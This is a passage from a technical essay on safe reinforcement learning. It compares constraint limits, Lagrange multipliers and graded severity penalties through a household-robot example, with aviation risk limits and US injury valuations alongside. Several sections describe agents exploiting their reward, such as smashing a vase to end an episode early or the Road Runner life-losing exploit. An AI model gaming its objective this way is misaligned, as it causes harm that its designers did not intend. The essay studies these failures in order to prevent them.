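If an injury has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost of an episode is the chance of an injury. If a harm can happen repeatedly, the limit applies to the average number of occurrences, so a robot could break 50 vases in one episode and still meet the limit if it broke very few in the others. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) also considers stricter limits on the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds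 a set amount, or on the average size of the excess.

Suppose the household robot takes action B in a share x of its chores and A in the rest. It breaks a vase with probability 0.5(1 − x) and injures someone with probability 0.1x. A vase limit of 0.4 requires x to be at least 0.2, and an injury limit of 0.05 requires x to be at most 0.5. B is slower, so the robot takes it as rarely as the vase limit allows, in one chore out of five. It then breaks a vase in 40% of chores and injures someone in 2%.

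### From limits to prices

The standard way to train such an agent uses a Lagrange multiplier for each limit. This is a number λ_i, never negative, that multiplies the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = W(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(C_i(\pi)-\kappa_i\big)$$

While the multipliers stay fixed, the limits only add a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary graded penalty of λ_i for each harm of class i. The difference is that the training program chooses the penalties. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, use a typical rule:

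$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda_i + \nu\,(\hat{C}_i - \kappa_i)\}$$

Here Ĉ_i is the current estimate of the cost and ν is a step size. The multiplier rises when the agent is over the limit and falls, possibly to zero, when the agent is under it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

This can go wrong for the household robot. Suppose that in each training round the robot finds the best action for the current penalties, and the program then updates both multipliers with a step size of 1.

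1. Both penalties start at zero, so the robot takes A. It exceeds the vase limit by 0.1, and the vase penalty rises by 0.1 per round.
2. Once the vase penalty passes 1.8, A's expected return is below −0.9 and the robot switches to B. It now breaks no vases but injures someone in 10% of chores, twice the limit.
3. The vase penalty drops by 0.4, and the robot returns to A for four rounds before it tries B again.

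The robot ends up taking B in one round out of five, which is exactly the right average. But in every round it exceeds one of the two limits, so the designer can't just stop training and use the latest policy.

Neural networks usually change their behaviour more gradually, but the textbook warns that they can oscillate too. It credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel with a 2020 remedy that also adjusts the multiplier according to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises this with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports less oscillation in simulated environments. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, to influence the agent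 before the multiplier has caught up. It also trains a network to set a separate multiplier for each state.

Each final multiplier measures how much reward the robot could gain if the designer relaxed the corresponding limit slightly, not how bad the harm is. In the household example, the multipliers settle around 1.8 for a broken vase and 0 for an injury because only the vase limit restricts the robot. The designer expresses severity through the limits alone, by tolerating less of the worse harm.

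Separate limits also let a designer adjust the tolerance for each harm independently. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tests this on CarGoal2, a simulated driving task in which a car incurs costs for entering hazards, touching vases and knocking them into motion. The benchmark normally adds these costs together, but the paper gives each one its own multiplier and a limit that can be changed after training. Relaxing only the hazard limit raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, and relaxing only the vase-motion limit raised the vase-motion cost from 1.67 to 5.16. With all three limits relaxed, the agent earned a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while an agent trained on the combined cost earned a return of 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

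Unlike a weight, a limit means the same thing in every house, but the robot may not be able to work within it everywhere. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied one cost limit of 20 to six simulated tasks. The agents still did well at walking and running. In two other tasks, pushing an object and pressing buttons, returns fell to near zero for all four methods tested, including one that had access to the true costs.

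### Tolerated risk in aircraft certification

Aviation regulators already use a separate limit for each class of harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts the possible failures of an airliner's systems by the severity of their effects and gives a tolerated probability for each class.

| Severity class | Typical effect on people | Tolerated average probability per flight hour |
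|---|---|---|
| Minor | some physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion |

Failures with no effect on safety have no limit. Each step up in severity reduces the tolerated probability by a factor of 100.

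These figures limit each class of failure separately, so a manufacturer can't make up for a more frequent catastrophic failure by eliminating hazardous ones. Treating the figures as severity weights, with each class 100 times as bad as the one before, would allow that trade if the manufacturer eliminated enough hazardous failures.

The figures apply to each possible failure, not to the whole class. An airplane with 100 different catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. The figures are also approximate, and the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the figure for the two worst classes. The guidance doesn't have the force of law. Meeting a figure isn't always enough, because the underlying regulation also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

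A learning agent would have trouble with limits this low because the multiplier rule needs an estimate of how often the harm happens. A robot that causes one death per billion hours would have to run for about a billion hours to cause one. Aircraft manufacturers rely on engineering analysis, combining the failure rates of components and checking what could make several of them fail together. A designer who wants limits like these for a robot needs a model of how the harm occurs, or a less severe event to count instead.

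### Why a fixed penalty cannot replace a limit

Even if training finds the right multipliers, using them as fixed penalties does not ensure the intended behavior. Penalties of 1.8 for a broken vase and 0 for an injury only make A and B tie, as the uniform penalty of 2.25 did, so they do not make the household robot take B exactly one time in five.

Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that starts in a safe state. It can stay there and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads to a failure state, where it incurs a penalty p. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on the discounted chance of failure is 0.01. If the agent takes the risky action with probability θ, its discounted chance of failure is 0.1θ, so the best policy within the limit has θ = 0.1. If the designer uses a penalty instead of the limit, the agent's return is

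$$0.1\,\theta\,(1-0.1\,p).$$

Below a penalty of 10, the agent does best by always taking the risky action, and above 10 by never taking it. At exactly 10 the bracket is zero, so every value of θ gives the same return. The only penalty that makes the right policy optimal also makes it optimal to fail every time. (This calculation treats the decision as a single choice. If the agent faces it again at every step, the best probability is 1/11, but the critical penalty is still 10.)

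Strong duality guarantees that a constrained MDP has multipliers at which the right policy is one of the best, but other policies may tie with it and break the limit. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because the agent then only has to stay in the viability kernel, and any penalty above the deterrence threshold keeps it there. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalties where the agent can avoid failure completely, and suggest risk limits where it can't. The household robot can't avoid failure completely.

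A more elaborate penalty can at least guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. Jiang and colleagues add the cost incurred so far to the agent's state, and penalise an episode only if its total cost exceeds the limit. They prove that any large enough penalty produces a policy within the limit. In their example, the limit is 4, and the agent chooses among three routes, each of which it must take at least 10% of the time. Two routes give a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third gives a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. An ordinary multiplier has to reach 2.6 before the agent mostly takes the third route, because it also penalises the third route's cost. With the new method, a multiplier of 1.1 is enough.

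This guarantees that the agent meets the limit, but not that it earns as much reward as the limit allows. Both methods earn an expected reward of 4 in the example, while an agent that took the costly routes half the time would earn 5.5 and still meet the limit. The method also helps little with a harm that can happen only once. If an injury has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.05, the first injury exceeds the limit, so the new penalty is the same as an ordinary one.

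Skalse and Abate extend the point from the best policy to the ranking of all policies. They consider a designer who ranks policies by safety until they meet a limit, then by task reward. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, by the same theorem that rules out a single reward for strict priority. The exceptions are problems where every policy meets the limit, where no policy is safer than the limit requires, or where safety and task reward give the same ranking.

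The household robot, with its vase limit of 0.4, shows why. As x increases from 0 to 0.2, the policies improve because they get closer to the limit. Beyond 0.2 they get worse because the robot is slower. But the expected value of any single reward changes linearly with x, so it can't rise until 0.2 and then fall.

### Randomness and starting points

The best policy under a limit may have to be random, as it is for the household robot. Neither deterministic policy meets both limits, because A breaks too many vases and B injures too many people. The designer could replace the random choice with a schedule that produces the same averages, such as taking B on every fifth chore. The robot would then have to keep count of its chores, and the original model doesn't include that count in the state.

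*Beyond Scalar Rewards* traces this to the axioms of expected utility. Strict priority violates only continuity, but constrained MDPs violate independence as well. Suppose the injury limit is 5%. One policy earns 10 with a 4% chance of injury, and another earns 5 with no chance of injury, so the designer prefers the first. Now she mixes each with a third policy, which has an 8% chance of injury, by tossing a fair coin to decide which of the two to run. The first mixture has a 6% chance of injury, which is over the limit, and the second has a 4% chance. Her preference reverses even though she mixed both policies with the same third one, which violates independence.

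Unlike in an ordinary MDP, the right behaviour can also depend on how often the robot starts in each place. Suppose its chores begin either in a nursery, where every policy has an 8% chance of injuring someone, or in a kitchen, where it can be careful (no risk) or fast (4%). The overall limit is 5%. If half the chores begin in the nursery, those chores use up 4 of the 5 percentage points, and the robot can be fast in only half of its kitchen chores. If one chore in ten begins in the nursery, it can always be fast in the kitchen.

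The designer could set a limit for each starting state instead, but no policy would meet a 5% limit in the nursery. A running allowance, as in the CarGoal2 experiment, lets the agent account for the harm it has already caused. This is useful for minor harms that add up, but not for a single injury that uses up the whole allowance.

### No credit for staying below a limit

Within the limits, only task reward counts. A robot with an injury limit of 5% gains nothing by reducing its injury rate from 4% to zero, and will keep the rate at 4% if doing so increases its reward at all.

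If the household robot always took A, it would injure nobody and break a vase in 50% of chores. To get broken vases down to 40%, it takes B often enough to injure someone in 2% of chores. The designer allows injuries in up to 5% of chores, so this is within her limit, but she surely didn't mean to accept two injuries to save ten vases. With a severity weight of 5 or more on injuries, the robot would have stayed with A. A strict limit on a mild harm can therefore raise the risk of injury, even when the designer has set a much lower limit for injuries.

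She can lower the injury limit, or she can keep a graded penalty in the reward alongside the limits, so that the robot still earns more reward for being safer than required. The second option needs the weights she was trying to avoid, though they matter less because the limits rule out the worst trades. Strict priority avoids the problem by always choosing the lowest attainable risk. In a path-planning example in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the agent goes around an unsafe region under either strict priority or a limit of zero, but can take a shortcut through part of it when the limit is above zero.

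### When the limits conflict

Suppose the designer lowers the injury limit to 1% and keeps the vase limit at 40%. The injury limit now allows the robot to take B in at most 10% of chores, but the vase limit requires it to take B in at least 20%. No policy meets both limits, and the constrained MDP doesn't define a second-best answer.

Both multipliers keep rising during training, and with equal step sizes the robot ends up taking B in about 20% of chores. The injury rate is then almost 2%, nearly double its limit, while the rate of broken vases is 40.2%, just over its limit. The update rule in effect gives priority to the vases because it compares violations in percentage points, and B reduces the chance of a broken vase by five times as much as it raises the chance of an injury.

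Recent work handles such conflicts by ranking the limits by importance. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025) does this for controllers that must resolve conflicts in real time. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) applies the idea to a robot arm moving near three obstacles, each with its own safety condition. The arm hit the more important obstacles in some tests when the controller treated all the conditions equally. When the controller could relax the less important conditions, the arm never hit the most important obstacle, and any collisions were with the other two.

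Yang and colleagues train a learning agent on recorded driving data in phases. The agent first reduces crashes until they are under their limit, then does the same for speeding, and then maximises reward while the multipliers hold both down. It met both limits in a driving simulator, and did so again with the order of crashes and speeding reversed. The researchers also trained agents on a weighted sum, with crash weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000, but none was as safe. This is only modest evidence against weights, because the speeding weight was always 1 and other combinations might have worked.

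*Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, though of a planner rather than a trained policy. Its method, TierCEM, repeatedly generates 1,200 random plans and discards those that break the most important rule, then those that break the next, and so on. If a rule would eliminate every remaining plan, the planner keeps the ones that break it least and ignores all lower-ranked rules. It then generates new plans similar to the best 24.

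In the test, a simulated vehicle is supposed to follow a lane that passes through a forbidden region. To reach the goal, it must either leave the lane or cross the region. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues ran each method 20 times with avoiding the region ranked above staying in the lane, and 20 times with the ranking reversed.

| Method | Runs that reached the goal (of 40) | Runs that broke the more important rule | Runs that broke the less important rule |
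|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Both limits treated jointly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| Weighted sum, tuned weights | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The weighted sum did as well as TierCEM once one weight was 25 times the other, and the weighted sum reached the goal in half as many steps when the lane rule was the more important one. TierCEM's advantage is that the researchers didn't have to find that ratio or swap the weights when the rules' order of importance changed.

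The method that treated the limits jointly never broke a rule because the vehicle never reached the goal, and standing still satisfies both limits indefinitely. TierCEM can stall in the same way if progress towards the goal is ranked last, so in these runs the researchers ranked it first, above both rules. That may be reasonable for lane markings, but a designer who did the same for the household robot would be ranking the chore above the safety of the people in the house.

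## Whether grading preserves the deterrence guarantee

A designer who wants to keep everything in the reward needs to know whether large penalties still deter harm when they differ in size. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggested weighting their penalty but left the details to future work, so the calculations below are original unless a source is cited.

For the household robot, the deterrence guarantee holds for any uniform penalty above 2.5. Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 3 for a broken vase and 1,000 for an injury. Action A then has an expected return of −0.5 × 3 = −1.5, and B has −0.9 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −100.9. The robot takes A and causes harm in half of its chores. With a uniform penalty of 3, it would have taken B and caused harm in a tenth of them, so raising the injury penalty from 3 to 1,000 makes harm five times as likely, even though both penalties are above 2.5.

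This is a counterexample to the theorem as published. The theorem requires the reward in every unsafe state to be below the Minmax penalty, but it doesn't require those rewards to be equal. Under the theorem, every optimal policy should then have the lowest attainable chance of harm, but A doesn't.

Most designers would welcome this failure, because nobody gets hurt under A. But the deterrence guarantee is about how often harm occurs, and an agent that causes harm less often can still do more damage. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports a simulated driving test in which a car trained with an older method had 0.13 collisions per episode at an average impact speed of 4.6 km/h, while a car trained with the paper's own method had 0.20 collisions per episode at 0.7 km/h. If damage is proportional to impact speed, the car with fewer collisions did about four times as much damage per episode. Each figure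 averages only three training runs with widely varying results, so the example illustrates the distinction but is weaker evidence about which method is better.

### The step that needs equal penalties

When they compare the supposedly optimal policy with a safe one, Nangue Tasse and colleagues write the difference in expected penalties as the difference in the chance of harm, multiplied by a single unsafe reward. That is correct if every harm has the same penalty. Otherwise the two policies may end in different unsafe states, and the chance of each harm needs its own penalty:

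$$\sum_i p_i\,h_i(\pi^*) \;-\; \sum_i p_i\,h_i(\pi_{safe})$$

For the household robot, the proof relies on the switch from A to B reducing expected penalties by at least 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. With penalties of 3 and 1,000, the switch removes 1.5 in expected penalties but adds 100, a net increase of 98.5.

The original guarantee does survive if the penalties are close enough together. Let p_min and p_max be the smallest and largest penalties, h the lowest attainable chance of harm, and δ the probability gap, here for harm of any kind. A policy that isn't safe has an expected penalty of at least p_min(h + δ), and a safe policy has one of at most p_max h. If ΔW is the most ordinary reward that a switch between policies can cost, the safe policy is sure to win when

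$$p_{min}\,\delta - (p_{max}-p_{min})\,h > \Delta W.$$

With a vase penalty of 3, this becomes 1.2 − 0.1(p_max − 3) > 0.9, so the injury penalty has to stay below 6. The robot's choice also changes at 6, where both actions have an expected return of −1.5. The robot takes B and sometimes injures people if the injury penalty is lower than that, and takes A if it is higher.

Raising the vase penalty allows a higher ratio of injury penalty to vase penalty, but the inequality can hold only if that ratio is below 1 + δ/h, however large the penalties are. This limit is 5 for the household robot, so a designer who thinks an injury is more than five times as bad as a broken vase can't have both her grades and the original guarantee.

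### What the agent minimizes instead

One part of the guarantee holds however the penalties are graded, as long as each is above ΔW/δ. An optimal policy then never does more harm than another policy in one class unless it does less in some other class. If one policy does more harm than another in some classes and less in none, switching to the other lowers the total penalty by at least p_min δ, which is more than the reward the switch could lose. The robot therefore won't break vases just to save time, but it may break them to avoid harming people, or harm people to avoid breaking vases.

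To settle trades between classes, write each penalty as a common scale k multiplied by the severity weight w_i of its class. A policy's expected severity is the chance of each harm multiplied by its weight, added up over the classes:

$$S(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,h_i(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = W(\pi) - k\,S(\pi)$$

If a broken vase has a weight of 1 and an injury has a weight of 10, A's expected severity is 0.5 and B's is 1, measured in broken vases.

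With graded penalties, a large enough scale guarantees that every optimal policy has the lowest attainable expected severity and earns as much task reward as possible at that severity. The scale required depends on the severity gap σ, the smallest non-zero difference in expected severity between two deterministic policies.

1. Suppose an optimal policy doesn't have the lowest expected severity. Some deterministic policy then does, and the difference between them is at least σ if the optimal policy is deterministic too.
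2. Switching to the less severe policy saves at least kσ in expected penalties.
3. The switch costs at most ΔW in ordinary reward.
4. If k is greater than ΔW/σ, the switch raises the expected return, so the first policy wasn't optimal after all.

Like the original guarantee, the result extends to random policies. When all the weights are 1, expected severity is the chance of harm, σ is the probability gap, and the result reduces to the original guarantee. Replacing C with σ in the Minmax formula gives a counterpart with a scale of (R_MAX − R_MIN)D/σ, provided the reward range includes zero.

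The scale of the penalties determines how harm compares with task reward, while the weights determine how harms compare with each other. Multiplying every penalty by ten makes an injury and a broken vase both count for more against task reward, but it doesn't change how much worse the injury is than the vase. Once the scale is above the threshold, only the ratios between the weights determine which of two harms the agent chooses.

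| Weight of an injury (vase = 1) | Expected severity of A | Expected severity of B | Scale needed for the less severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | above 2.25, for B |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | above 3, for B |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | above 9, for B |
| 4.9 | 0.5 | 0.49 | above 90, for B |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | a tie, which A wins because it is faster |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | any, for A |

In the second row, a weight of 2 and a scale of 2.6 give penalties of 2.6 and 5.2, both above the Minmax penalty of 2.5. A has an expected return of −1.3 and B of −1.42, so the robot takes A, even though B causes harm less often and its harm is less severe by the designer's own weights. The penalties have the ratio she wanted but fail to deter the robot from the worse option, because she set the scale using the threshold for uniform penalties, 2.5, when the threshold for graded penalties is 3.

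### Choosing the scale

As the weight approaches 5, the two actions become almost equally severe, so the threshold goes to infinity. A designer with many severity classes and thousands of policies will usually have some near-ties, and she won't know how close they are.

Fortunately, a scale below the threshold does limited damage. An optimal policy can't lose to the least severe one, so its extra expected penalty, k times its extra severity, is at most the ordinary reward it gains. This gives

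$$S(\pi^*) - S_{min} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta W}{k}.$$

With a scale of 10, the household robot's expected severity is at most 0.09 of a vase per chore above the minimum. At that scale and a weight of 4.9, the robot takes the wrong action, but the error is only 0.01 of a vase. A designer can use this bound without knowing the severity gap. The bound also applies to the robot arm with continuously variable speed, for which no finite penalty removed all of the risk. For a designer who accepts a small error, this bound is probably more useful than the exact guarantee.

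Letting the agent learn the scale is riskier. In the algorithm of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, the scale would be the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates. Suppose an injury has a weight of 10, and the robot sometimes gets into a position from which it will injure someone one time in five, whatever it does. If the current scale is k, the value of that position is about −0.2 × 10k = −2k. The estimates then differ by at least 2k, so the algorithm doubles the scale, which lowers the value and causes another doubling. With a weight of 1, the value would be about −0.2k, and the scale would not keep growing this way. The designer could prevent the repeated doubling by setting the scale from a separate set of value estimates in which every weight is 1.

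### Harm that the agent can avoid completely

If some policy is certain to cause no harm, then h is zero in the condition for the original guarantee, and the difference between the penalties drops out, leaving p_min δ > ΔW. The designer can then penalize an injury a billion times as heavily as a broken vase, and the optimal policy will still cause neither as long as the vase penalty is above the threshold.

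The theorem of Massiani and colleagues gives the same result with discounting. They prove it for a single penalty, but the proof only requires that failure be penalized by at least that amount, so the smallest of several penalties can take its place. An agent that starts in the viability kernel never incurs a penalty, so the grades don't affect its behaviour. A robot that can walk around both the vase and the baby does so, however the designer ranks them.

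Grades above the threshold therefore change the optimal behaviour only where some harm is unavoidable. That may be because every available action carries a risk, as in the household example, or because the agent has already left the viability kernel. A car going too fast to stop may still be able to steer into a traffic cone instead of a pedestrian. A uniform penalty gives it no incentive to do so unless the collision with the cone would happen later.

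### Which penalties to put above the threshold

The household robot can't refuse its chore. If it could, a designer would also have to decide which harms justify refusing. Suppose a robot has three options and receives the task reward whether or not anything goes wrong.

| Option | Task reward | Chance of a broken vase | Chance of an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Careful method | 8 | 0.01 | 0 |
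| Decline the chore | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The careful method beats the fast one when the injury penalty is above 2/0.001 = 2,000. Declining beats the careful method when the vase penalty is above 8/0.01 = 800. The designer can set both penalties above their thresholds, only the injury penalty, or neither.

| Penalties above the threshold | Vase penalty | Injury penalty | Return of fast / careful / decline | Choice |
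|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,000 | 100,000 | −100 / −2 / 0 | decline |
| Injury only | 100 | 10,000 | −1 / 7 / 0 | careful |
| Neither | 100 | 1,000 | 8 / 7 / 0 | fast |

With both penalties above the threshold, the robot gives up the chore to avoid breaking one vase in a hundred attempts, and it would do so even if the chore were worth 9 instead of 8. The guarantee requires this behavior. An extreme case is an agent whose reward consists only of penalties. *DriveVLM-RL* includes one, a simulated car that received −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. On test routes it averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached a destination. A car whose reward also included speed and lane-keeping finished half of its routes but had 0.50 collisions per episode, compared with 0.07 for the penalty-only car.

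If only the injury penalty is above the threshold, the robot does the chore carefully and accepts the risk to the vase. The designer gives up any guarantee about vases. The robot will raise the chance of breaking one by a percentage point for any gain above 1, and it will smash one on purpose for a gain above 100. Designers usually grade penalties because vases matter less than people, so many would accept this.

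If neither penalty is above the threshold, the robot injures someone in one chore out of a thousand to gain 2 per chore. It then trades every harm, including injury to people, for reward at a fixed rate. A penalty of zero is the limiting case. In a further experiment in *DriveVLM-RL*, hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist had no penalty and didn't end the episode. By the end of training, cars trained by three different methods were still hitting at least one such person in 27% to 34% of episodes.

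The case for the middle option depends on the zero in the careful method's last column. Suppose the careful method injures someone once in a million chores. With a vase penalty of 100, the robot then declines the chore if the injury penalty is above 7 million and does it if the penalty is lower. In a house where every useful action carries some slight risk to people, a penalty high enough to guarantee the fewest injuries stops the robot from doing any work. A designer who wants the work done has to set the injury penalty below the threshold, which means deciding how much reward justifies how much risk to a person.

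She also can't assume a penalty will stay on the same side of the threshold when she changes the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When it earned reward only for reaching its target position and stopping there, any penalty above zero kept it safe. When it earned the same reward for being near the target at any speed, it needed a penalty of 111. A third reward, which discouraged high speeds and thruster use, raised the required penalty to 136.

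### Breaking a vase to end the episode

Under strict priority, a robot may smash a vase to avoid carrying a pan of boiling water, and a graded penalty can have the same effect. Suppose a broken vase has a penalty of 100, an injury has a penalty of 10,000, and either one ends the episode. Carrying the pan earns 10 if it goes well, but there is a 2% chance that the robot will scald someone, so the expected return is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −190.2. Smashing a vase has a return of −100, so the robot does that instead.

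This doesn't violate the guarantee for graded penalties, because the expected severity is 1 for smashing the vase and 2 for carrying the pan. The mistake is in the model, where all danger ends with the episode, whereas in the real kitchen somebody still has to move the pan off the stove.

A large uniform penalty gives the robot no incentive to break a vase to escape a risk of injury, because a certain penalty of 10,000 is far worse than a 2% chance of the same penalty. Under a uniform penalty, the robot causes harm to end the episode only if the penalty is too small to outweigh what it would lose by continuing, and the designer can fix that by raising the penalty. Raising graded penalties by the same factor doesn't help, because the penalty for breaking the vase is still smaller than the expected penalty for risking injury. If the lowest risk of injury the robot can achieve is r, and task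 reward is negligible, the robot does better by breaking a vase whenever the injury penalty is more than 1/r times the vase penalty. The large ratios that approximate strict priority make this worse, since at a ratio of 10,000 the robot would break a vase to escape any risk of injury above 1 in 10,000.

The incentive to stop early is well known in theory. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) studies an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If all its rewards are negative, the agent takes any action that leads to certain immediate death, because death counts as zero, but it avoids such actions if its rewards are never negative. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a simple three-state version of this problem. The agent can move between two of the states until time runs out, or enter the third and end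 the episode. It should end the episode at once if the reward is −1 per step, and stay as long as it can if the reward is +1.

Trained agents do find strategies like this. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a known exploit in the video game Road Runner. The agent learns to lose a life at a precise moment on the first level so that it repeats part of that level, where it scores more than on the second. The exploit earns extra points rather than avoiding a penalty, but the agent still accepts a harm for a later benefit.

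The designer could add a penalty for leaving the chore unfinished, much as *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* penalizes stopping in the wrong place. This works less well when outcomes are random. In the kitchen, an extra penalty of 91 would be enough to save the vase, but the robot would then carry the pan and scald someone one time in fifty.

A better remedy is to give the robot a harmless way to stop, such as leaving the pan and calling a person, with a penalty well below that of any harm. If this penalty is 5, the robot never smashes a vase to avoid the task, and it carries the pan itself only when the chance of scalding someone is below about 0.15%. The model doesn't cover whether the person then carries the pan more safely.

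### Serious harm that comes late

Discounting can reverse the order of two harms even when nothing is random. If the discount factor is below 1, the guarantee for graded penalties still holds, but the agent minimizes discounted severity.

Suppose a robot is holding a heavy pot. It can put the pot down now on a shelf, where it will crush a vase for a penalty of 100, or leave it on the edge of the counter, where it will fall on someone's foot 22 steps later for a penalty of 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later penalty counts for only 1,000 × 0.9²² = 98.5 now, so the robot leaves the pot on the edge of the counter. If the pot were going to fall one step sooner, the injury would count for 109 and the robot would crush the vase instead.

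Multiplying both penalties by the same amount does not change this choice, and increasing the ratio between them only makes the reversal happen at a longer delay. The table shows the delay at which the worse harm starts to count for less than the milder one.

| Discount factor | Worse harm has 10 times the penalty | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 steps | 44 steps | 66 steps |
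| 0.99 | 230 steps | 459 steps | 688 steps |
| 0.999 | 2,302 steps | 4,603 steps | 6,905 steps |

For a robot that makes ten decisions per second, 22 steps take about two seconds and 230 take 23 seconds. Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same number of steps, so raising the discount factor helps much more than increasing the penalty.

A larger penalty can still make up for the delay when the agent can avoid all harm. But if the alternative is another harm, increasing every penalty by the same factor increases both sides of the comparison.

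The designer can also penalize the mistake that leads to the harm. Massiani and colleagues recommend that if one unsafe state leads to another, she should penalize the first. Here she would apply the full penalty of 1,000 when the robot leaves the pot on the edge. She can do this only if she knows which positions make the injury inevitable. Thomas and colleagues don't expect designers to know this, since it would require knowing how the environment behaves. Their agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to look ten steps ahead. With their discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step delay reduces a penalty by only about 10%, so it could reverse the order of two harms only if their penalties were nearly equal.

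### Harm that doesn't end the episode

In a real house, a robot that breaks a vase can later break another. The guarantee extends to this case if expected severity uses the average number of harms in each class instead of the probability that one occurs. The same proof works if the number of harms and the ordinary reward have finite averages. But the threshold is usually higher, because an agent that continues after a harm can keep collecting reward.

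Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to such failures with a larger penalty, but leave the derivation to the reader. The larger penalty must deter an agent that could collect the highest possible reward forever after leaving the viability kernel, while still incurring at least one penalty within T_f steps. For rewards between 0 and 1, failure within ten steps and a lowest value of 0 inside the kernel, the penalty threshold rises from 13 to about 112 at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.9 it rises only from 23 to 32, because later rewards are discounted more heavily.

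The designer also has to decide what counts as one harm. Suppose she gives the robot a penalty of 100 for every step that a broken vase is on the floor, and a single penalty of 10,000 for an injury. Breaking the vase 200 steps before the end of the episode then adds up to 20,000, so the robot would injure someone to avoid breaking a vase that early. Penalizing only the step when the vase breaks avoids this. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar choice by counting two consecutive steps in regions with the same label as one violation. For other harms, duration is part of the severity. Holding someone's hand against a hot stove for ten seconds is much worse than for one second, and a penalty only on first contact would give the robot no reason to let go.

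Even when she counts each harm once, the total penalty can reverse her intended ranking of the harms. If the first harm ends the episode, a vase penalty of 100 and an injury penalty of 10,000 mean that the robot will accept at most a 1% chance of injury to save the vase. If the episode continues, the robot may be able to save 200 glasses, each with the same penalty as a vase. The total penalty for losing them all would be 20,000, so the robot would accept even a 100% chance of injuring someone to save them.

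The one experiment Nangue Tasse and colleagues report for this case had mixed results. They trained a simulated robot to reach goals among hazards in episodes of 1,000 steps, and replaced its reward with the learned uniform penalty on every step it spent in a hazard. The robot was safer during training than agents trained by three other methods, but it had trouble earning reward while avoiding the hazards. They note that their theory doesn't cover this environment. The spiral described above may have contributed to the robot's trouble, because repeated penalties can cause it without any grading. If the robot expects to spend two more steps in hazards, its value estimate falls to about −2k, and the algorithm doubles the penalty.

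One compromise is to end the episode only when a person gets hurt and let it continue after a vase breaks. The robot then can't avoid carrying the pan by smashing a vase. It could still end the episode by hurting someone, but with penalties of 100 for a vase and 10,000 for a person, that would reduce its total penalty only if it otherwise expected to break more than 100 vases in the remaining time.

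## Whether injury and property damage can be put on one scale

With severity weights, enough broken vases count as much as an injury, whereas under strict priority no number of them does. US transport officials take the first approach when they put a dollar value on injuries. A German ethics commission took the second when it told carmakers to put people ahead of property, however great the damage.

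### What a minor injury is worth

When US officials decide whether to pay for a safer road, they compare its cost with the injuries it would prevent, so they need a dollar value for an injury. They start from the value of a statistical life, which reflects how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, currently gives that $14.2 million figure, up from $9.1 million in 2012.

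The U.S. Department of Transportation (2011) told analysts to value nonfatal injuries as fractions of the current value of a statistical life, with a fraction for each level of severity. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, still uses the same fractions. If the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, these fractions give the following values.

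| Injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 |
| Fatal | 1 | $14,200,000 |

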